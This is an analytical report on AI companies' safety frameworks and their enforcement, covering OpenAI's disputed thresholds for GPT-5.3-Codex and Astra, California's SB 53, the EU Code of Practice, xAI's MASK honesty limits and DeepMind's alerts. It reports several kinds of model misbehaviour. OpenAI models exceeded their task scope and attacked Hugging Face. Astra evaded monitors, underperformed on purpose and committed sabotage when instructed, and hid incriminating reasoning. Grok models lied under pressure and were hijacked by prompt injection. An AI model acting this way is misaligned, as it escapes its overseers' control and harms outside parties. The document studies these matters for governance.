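| The same row warns of models escaping control "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | This describes a danger and sets no condition | Without long-range autonomy, the danger does not arise |
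| The row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any tracked category | Every High model needs a report | A High model needs one only if it also has long-range autonomy |
| An appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company can use to show safety | OpenAI may rely on a model's limits, but has to argue the point in a report | The appendix is illustrative and does not decide when a report is due |

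The critics have the better reading. OpenAI wrote explicit limits into the safeguard requirements, applying the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, but it put nothing about autonomy in either. The appendix also supports the critics, because OpenAI would have little use for the argument that a model lacks autonomy if the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

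The rule's purpose gives OpenAI some support, because the cyber row contains only one reason to fear the model itself, and that reason depends on autonomy. The phrase had also been in the framework since April 2025, so OpenAI did not add the condition for this release. But it could have followed the stricter reading with modest effort, by writing a Safeguards Report that based its argument on the model's lack of autonomy.

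That report might not have been convincing. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of command-line work. Its own cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found the model better than earlier ones at sabotage when told to commit it, though it rarely acted covertly. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

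Other results favoured OpenAI. The security company Irregular gave the model multi-stage attacks to plan and carry out under realistic constraints, and the model completed none of them. OpenAI told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed what the substitute tests showed.

The definitions of the two abilities also overlap. One way to reach High is to automate a cyberattack from start to finish, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. Long-range autonomy means carrying out something like a cyberattack without human direction. It may also require other abilities, such as deceiving people, but a company that cannot rule out automated cyberattacks can hardly be confident that its model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason to apply safeguards, but took uncertainty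 about its autonomy as a reason not to apply them.

OpenAI announced its interpretation on the day it released the model, and the model's compliance depended on that interpretation. OpenAI had expected a High cyber model since November, so it had more than two months to amend the framework. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. That criticism is fair even if OpenAI accurately reported what it originally intended.

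### What California's SB 53 makes binding

California's Senate Bill 53 followed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom convened experts to work out how the state should regulate frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom signed the new bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

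The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires such a developer to write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model reaches one. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that companies must update the framework annually and report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. They must also publish summaries of those assessments when they release a new frontier model.

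The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars, so a risk could be covered by the law without meeting the company's definition.

SB 53 makes it a violation for a company to break its own published framework, since publication would achieve little if companies could ignore it. The law separately prohibits misleading statements about compliance, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, if the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI could therefore have broken it through an honest mistake without misleading anyone when it said it was confident it had complied.

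Under the California law, a company may change its framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore have added its condition about autonomy in January 2026, published a reason, and released the model under the new wording. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He summarized it as requiring a company to adopt a plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it, and change it when necessary.

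Only the state's attorney general can sue for a violation. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and a large company would probably lose more by delaying an important model for a day. A lawsuit may still matter because it brings publicity and can force a company to hand over documents.

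### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 does not set the level of danger at which a company must act. "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Johnston told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. A company could set its threshold far above anything its models can do and still comply.

The law also does little to restrict when a company can change its threshold. Suppose a company's framework treats a score of 50 as dangerous and its new model scores 52. The company can raise the threshold to 55 on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its justification four weeks later. The law does not set a standard for a good justification or require anyone outside the company to accept it. Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before a release would have been lawful under such a rule.

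Enforcement also gives companies a reason to write vaguer commitments. A company can be caught breaking a promise to apply a particular safeguard at a particular score, but almost never a promise to consider appropriate measures. OpenAI's defence shows the value of loose wording, because its best argument was that the requirement was unclear. A state that wants enforceable criteria may therefore have to say how specific they must be.

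In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the law. According to Forlini, OpenAI committed in this document to assess each new model for four risks, and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. The risks are cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is closely related to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its main framework thirteen months earlier.

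In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not followed the new document either. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the system cards gave a risk tier. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the new document explains how its practices fit with regulation.

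This allegation should be easier to settle than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends on whether a system card contains a risk tier, not on the meaning of a phrase about autonomy. OpenAI might still have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, and the question would then be what it had promised to disclose. The reply also raises a problem for the law. If the binding document mostly restates a voluntary one, the state needs to know which one a company must follow when they differ.

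### The European Code of Practice

The European Union asks companies for more before they release a model. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess.

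For each risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, based at least partly on what models can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards work less well than expected. If it does not find the risks acceptable, it may not go ahead with developing or releasing the model.

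The rule about an unreached tier resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise, dropped in 2025, to write the tests for each safety level before it had a model at the level below. Under the rule, a company whose model passes the highest tier has to define another, so there should always be a criterion that nobody has yet had a reason to bend. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a company's framework under that law could consist entirely of thresholds its models have already passed.

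Europe also lets the company decide where each tier lies and amend its framework later. The main difference is who sees the changes. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office its framework and any update within five business days of confirming them, with a log of how and why the text changed, but the public may get only a summary. In California the public gets the framework itself, and the company has time to explain a change after making it. The European system is better suited to catching a late revision, provided that the regulator has the staff to read it and is willing to object.

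The AI Act also allows much larger fines than California's law. From August 2026, it lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is roughly fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Enforcement so far

The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation has not led to a public ruling. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, Fortune (2026) reported.

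The July attack does not settle who was right in February, because it involved later, experimental models and a test may not count as large-scale internal deployment. But it was close to the danger described in the cyber row, and OpenAI had already acknowledged that its monitoring could not stop such an event while it was happening.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The office also writes that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told Barmann that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified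 (*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

The state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies", the kind of failure SB 53 was written to punish. Yet the complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These suit the state's aims better in some respects, because it wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while the penalty for breaking a framework under SB 53 is a fine. A court could also hold OpenAI responsible for the attack under the older laws without deciding what its cyber row meant.

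The suit also shows how hard it is for a government to check a company's account. The attorney general served an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

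*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by thirteen writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, appeared six days before the suit. It says SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to verify what they claim. According to the report, the law deliberately lets companies choose the criterion, because legislators who fix rules too early may entrench bad ones, and the evidence companies disclose can inform stricter laws later. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

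California so far relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. Ziosi et al. say that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Ziosi et al. also list basic choices California faces early in implementation, including which companies to cover and how detailed a framework should be. The level of detail matters most for cases like GPT-5.3-Codex. If California had required thresholds and safeguards clear enough for two outside readers to reach the same verdict, OpenAI would have had to settle the role of autonomy when it published its framework.

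## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and the Astra model

Six months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a model that might have reached Critical, the level above High. A High rating restricts how OpenAI may release and use a model, while a Critical rating can stop OpenAI from developing it.

### The rule before Astra

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Words like "many" and "novel" leave room for argument, but evaluators can at least test a model on these tasks.

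If a model reached the threshold, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. This applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, because a model this good at hacking could do damage from inside the company.

OpenAI can end the halt it promised by writing the missing standard itself, and nobody outside the company has to approve that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, criticized OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

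OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. If it had done so, it would have set the standard before it had a model to judge. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026, almost four months before the results that caused alarm.

### August and September 2026

In July, OpenAI models went beyond the scope of their task during an internal evaluation of their cyber abilities and compromised Hugging Face systems. Nobody had told them to target that company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test them fully. Astra, a more capable model still in development, was not involved. Later that summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks.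 OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It tightened its security controls, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

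Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a wider slowdown. Much of it concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI gave another update on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks after the July incident, then continued on a smaller scale |
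| The largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra | Held back until August 28 |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Paused until it complied, with a significant amount still on hold on August 18 |
| Astra training and evaluation that met the requirements | Continued |
| Safety and alignment research | Moved first to the new, more secure environments |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on September 1 |

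OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the incident, which did not involve Astra. The threshold had a narrower effect, adding stricter controls and wider monitoring for one model. A company that had waited for a test result would have slowed down later.

On August 18, OpenAI also announced a system to fill a gap in its monitoring, which until then had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, and had not covered all training that involved tools. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably breached a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

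This is the most precise rule OpenAI set in advance during the episode. It has a deadline, and uncertainty counts in favour of stopping, but a fast model could still do a lot in an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is a substantial amount for a company that always wants more.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in browser software made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also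 found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its advanced cyber functions. A wider group of defenders was to get access later through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. For everyone else, OpenAI limited the model to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security and blocked it from creating attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

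### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

The release came 27 days after the first warning, and OpenAI continued to develop Astra for at least part of that time. Whether this broke the promise to halt depends on when the requirement to halt began and what was enough to end it.

The framework's wording favours OpenAI. The duty applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not make that finding until September 1, when it already considered its safeguards sufficient. For a model that only appears likely to cross a threshold, the framework calls for OpenAI to start working on safeguards, and OpenAI did much more than that in August.

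The purpose of the rule, however, supports halting before a full investigation is finished. A halt that begins only afterward gives no protection during the investigation, when staff know least about the model. OpenAI had also set a precedent in February, when it applied the safeguards against misuse to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that the model was High. Treating Astra the same way would have meant stopping its development on August 7. OpenAI instead adopted the extra security that a Critical model needs but did not halt development.

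Even on this stricter reading, OpenAI could reply that the halt would have been short. It had promised to halt only until it had specified tougher security requirements, and by August 18 it had "defined and started implementing" them. But OpenAI published nothing for Critical models comparable to what the framework contains for High models, which is a detailed list of security controls and a procedure for assessing safeguards. It published only announcements describing some of what it had done. The fullest description of what the safeguards had to achieve came on September 1, four days after the company restarted its largest training run.

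The framework also requires OpenAI to choose a method for measuring each safeguard and an efficacy threshold, or minimum passing score. In the September 1 announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not say what score it had required, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was a pass. The improvement is large, but 8.5% of these attempts still got past the model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk is lower because OpenAI's classifiers add further protection.

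The evidence that Astra would stay within its task scope has a similar problem. OpenAI built a test from very hard hacking tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of simulated runs, and Astra never did. The difference is large, and the test was a sensible response to the July incident. But even zero failures in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, which is a lot for a model that runs many thousands of tasks.

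Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain which alignment tests it had constructed after training, and how this test related to the training and the incident. It added that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should consider Astra's awareness of being evaluated. These caveats don't change the scores, but they would have been more useful on September 3, when people were deciding whether to trust the model.

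According to the system card, Astra also controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it, which weakens the case for relying on monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI has mostly seen this behavior when it told the model to do it, and its other tests suggest that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor. Still, OpenAI released its most dangerous model while one of its main safeguards was becoming less effective, and it had not said beforehand how much monitorability it was willing to lose.

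OpenAI deserves more credit for deciding that Astra met the Critical threshold. The examples it published concern a browser and an operating system, and a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that these were not "many" critical systems. Anthropic had said in August that it had not crossed its own threshold for automated research, with an estimate just below it. OpenAI read its threshold broadly and accepted the most serious rating in its framework. The rating may have been easier to accept because it did not delay the release much further. That fits Holden Karnofsky's argument that companies assess their models more honestly when the penalty is lighter, though one case cannot establish it.

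### The promised rewrite

OpenAI said on August 18 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting it. OpenAI wanted the new version to combine its safeguards for training and release, and to reflect what future models can do and where they operate. These changes would alter how OpenAI responds to dangerous models, but the company did not propose moving the Critical threshold.

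OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework was not ready when it announced its finding about Astra on September 1. *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI restated the old definition almost word for word. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". For October 7 to November 9, OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists a new version of its rules for model behavior but no new Preparedness Framework. On November 18, OpenAI described its current protections in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December.

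The threshold therefore kept its wording, and only the response to it changed. This is better than the reverse, because anyone can compare OpenAI's verdict on Astra with a definition that is more than a year older than the model. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for the safeguards, because OpenAI has not yet written its Critical standard. When it does, it will already have released Astra and called its safeguards sufficient, so it will find it hard to adopt a standard that Astra would have failed.

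OpenAI's September 28 post shows why the order matters. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will one day be as thorough as safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that engineers in aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is safe enough. The proposed rule is a good one, and stricter than anything in the 2025 framework for models below Critical. But OpenAI proposed it a month after restarting its own largest run. It may have written such a document internally, but it had not told the public what one should contain.

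The promise to halt also has doubtful legal force. OpenAI stated in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that this newer document, not the Preparedness Framework, is its official framework under California's SB 53. If the promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California could not punish OpenAI under SB 53 simply for breaking it.

### A later pause and a proposal for shared limits

On November 30, the day Anthropic announced its own pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) dates the pause to September and quotes the essay's statement that it came "at a real competitive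 cost to OpenAI".

If that date is right, OpenAI paused a second time soon after restarting its largest run and declaring Astra's safeguards sufficient. The first pause was the two weeks after the July incident. Pausing twice in one summer and autumn would show that OpenAI is willing to make some sacrifice. But without a published rule for when such a pause begins and ends, outsiders cannot predict the next one or check that OpenAI has done what the pause was for.

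Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes their two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The argument for acting together is that a company that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors. Anthropic used the same argument when it dropped its promise to pause, but it concluded that it should promise less on its own, while OpenAI asks its competitors to make the same promise.

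On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring the limits by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI uses the logarithm of this number and tests its models on internal code kept out of their training. The score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

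Perplexity is attractive because it may reveal abilities nobody has thought to test for, whereas a threshold such as Critical in cybersecurity covers only dangers already described. But perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token.

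Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 units. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its error per token is 0.77. If the other divides it into 1,500, its error per token is 0.67. With a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop, although the models are equally good. Measuring the error per character would solve this problem, but the companies would still need to use the same text, which none of their models had seen.

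Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a more basic objection on December 4. The Rupture Brief reports his example that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same score, about 0.904. On Anthropic's internal capability index, GPT-4o gets 127 and o1 142.5. The difference came from training after the stage that perplexity measures. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Pachocki had partly anticipated this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", but he did not settle which ones or how to weight them. Kaplan also suggested placing outside evaluators inside companies, whereas OpenAI's essays do not name anyone to verify the scores.

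The largest gap is in the criterion itself. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis of the November 30 essay, notes that OpenAI left open both the first threshold and the evidence a company would need to pass the monitoring check. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since the proposal is an invitation to negotiate and OpenAI has promised more concrete proposals on pacing. But companies give up nothing by agreeing to a limit with no number, and they will find it harder to agree on a number once one of them has a model close to the limit.

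The pass mark may be even more contentious than the threshold. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes evades its monitors when told to, but it has seen little sign of the model doing so unprompted. Astra would fail a rule that a model must be unable to evade monitoring, but it might pass a rule that a model must show no inclination to do so in ordinary use. OpenAI could show how strict it wants the check to be by saying which rule it has in mind.

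## Numerical limits at xAI and early warnings at Google DeepMind

OpenAI proposed common limits in November 2026 without saying what the first one should be. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had already published two numerical limits. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, 2025, required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, before it could be deployed. Google DeepMind instead describes its thresholds in words and adds lower warning points meant to trigger before a model reaches a threshold.

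xAI was late with its numbers. In February 2025 it published xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), which covered only future models, and promised an update within three months. The final version took six. In the meantime xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The report that eventually followed has the same date as the framework and gives Grok 4 a dishonesty rate of 43%. For Grok 4, then, xAI published the limit together with a result that met it. Only later models faced a criterion fixed in advance.

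### What MASK measures

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. According to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, it focuses on situations where people expect honesty and a lie could mislead someone, such as professional communication and reporting statistics. In the procedure described in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the tester records the model's answer in a scenario where lying is to its advantage, asks separately what the model believes, and compares the two. For example, a model told to write for a tobacco company might deny that smoking causes cancer, but say that it does when asked neutrally.

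An answer counts as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and it explicitly contradicts them. This separates lying from being wrong, but it also makes the limit more lenient than it sounds, because the rate is a share of all 1,000 questions, including those on which the model has no consistent belief to contradict. If a model had consistent beliefs on 800 questions and lied on 480 of them, its rate would be 48% and it would pass, even though it lied on 60% of the questions where it could.

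The score also depends on the model's instructions. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that telling models to always be honest improved their honesty by about 12%, and xAI later found a much larger effect in one of its own models. The framework does not specify which instructions xAI should give a model during testing.

### The Grok results

The table shows the rates in seven of xAI's model cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and safety.

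| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test | Below 1 in 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 20, 2025 | 43% | Original | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | 71.9% | Original | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Original | Only with reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Original | Yes |
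| Grok 4.20 | April 7, 2026 | 27% | "Modified version" | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | July 14, 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | Limit no longer in the framework |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026, corrected August 17 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | Limit no longer in the framework |

xAI exceeded its limit within a week of publishing it. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that the 71.9% rate raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. That is a reasonable argument for giving coding models a different limit, but the framework had no such exception, and the card does not mention the limit at all. Earlier in the same card, xAI had explained that it ran the test because people could use the model for general chat.

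Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that an added instruction to be truthful cut the rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, but only from 63% to 54% without it, still above the limit. xAI had written in its framework that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users. A month later, it left that instruction out of Grok 4 Fast's standard prompt and recommended that developers add it themselves if truthfulness was particularly important to them.

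Grok 4.1 passed narrowly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says honesty training made the model lie less, yet both versions had higher rates of lying than Grok 4. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of such situations, a score of 49% has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 52%. xAI therefore could not be sure the model's true rate was under the limit, and its framework had no margin for measurement error.

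### How the test and the limit changed

xAI kept both numerical limits in the December 30 version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. From January 2026, breaking either limit could therefore have exposed the company to a fine.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK but doesn't explain the modification. xAI compares this with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure it had published for the original test. Either the modification made no difference to Grok 4's score or xAI compared results from two different tests. xAI also deployed Grok 4.20 in a mode in which several copies work together, but it reported no rate for that mode because the test's instructions interfered with those of the individual copies.

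xAI dropped the limit on June 30, 2026. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) contains neither MASK nor any other numerical limit. xAI now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI did not explain in the framework why it had dropped the numbers, which were the only measurable limits the public could see. The framework follows the European Code of Practice, and xAI says it reviews the risk tiers that the Code calls for, but the public document does not define them.

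Eight days later the company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). The company probably wasn't trying to get this model past the MASK limit, despite the awkward timing. Grok 4.20 had scored 27% three months earlier, and nothing suggests that Grok 4.5 would have come close to 50%.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduced MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. This is reasonable, since an actor who plays a liar is not lying. But MASK creates pressure partly by giving the model a role, so the new rule could also excuse some of the behaviour the test was designed to catch. The fall from 27% to 0.67% may come from a more honest model or from the new scoring. xAI could have distinguished these effects by scoring the same model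 under both the old and new rules.

The company calls the new rate a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 1.90%, almost triple the earlier figure. That is still low, but the company no longer publishes a limit above which it would have to stop a release.

The biology and chemistry limit is harder to track because xAI rarely published a matching figure. The Grok 4.1 card reports that the filter on users' questions missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When the questions included an attempt to manipulate the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. In its framework, xAI does not specify whether the limit of 1 in 20 applies to such attacks. The model might still refuse a question that gets past the filter, so these figures do not prove a breach. For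 Grok 4.20, xAI wrote only that its filter stopped almost all direct requests.

### A limit that current models already meet

A limit above a company's current results can still be useful as a backstop, because it can show when a new model is worse than the old one. xAI's limit did this twice in its first month. Outsiders could tell that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed from just the framework and a model card, whereas the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a phrase meant. But no consequence followed, and xAI released both models without describing either result as a breach.

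The limit was a very weak safety standard. A model could lie on 499 of 1,000 questions and still pass, and the limit gave xAI no reason to improve on Grok 4. Of the first five models in the table, only Grok 4.20 would have met a limit of 30%.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post written two weeks after the framework appeared, argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A lower threshold would not have met this objection, which is the post's main one. xAI used MASK to judge the danger of losing control of a model, and the two are somewhat connected, since a model that lies readily is harder to supervise. But a model with no aims of its own might lie because a user asks it to, and another model might answer every MASK question honestly because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem xAI acknowledges in the framework.

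A model can improve on one safety benchmark while getting worse on others. Between Grok 4.1 with reasoning and Grok 4.20, the MASK rate fell from 49% to 27%, but the success rate of attacks that hijack the model through hidden instructions rose from 5% to 33%, and the share of malicious tasks it carried out as an agent rose from 14% to 30%. Both of these latter measures matter for controlling a model that acts on its own. xAI had said in August and again in December 2025 that it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks, but it removed its existing thresholds before adding any.

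### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which describe abilities that could cause severe harm if the company took no further precautions. The first level for cyberattacks, for example, covers a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. This threshold is closer to the actual danger than a score on an honesty test, but someone has to estimate what an attack would have cost without the model. Such wording is also easy to revise. Anthropic, for example, repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research.

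Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations with an alert threshold below the critical level, because a model can improve between two rounds of testing. The gap between the two is a safety buffer, which serves the same purpose as the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 and models gain at most 15 points between rounds. With an alert at 65, a model that scores 64 can reach at most 79 by the next test. With an alert at 75, a model could score 74 without triggering it and reach 89 before the next test.

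In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert for the first cyber level. The company had not found that the model reached the level itself, but thought a later version might do so within months, so it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reached the alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In November, Gemini 3 Pro also reached the cyber alert, but the company said it did not reach any critical level.

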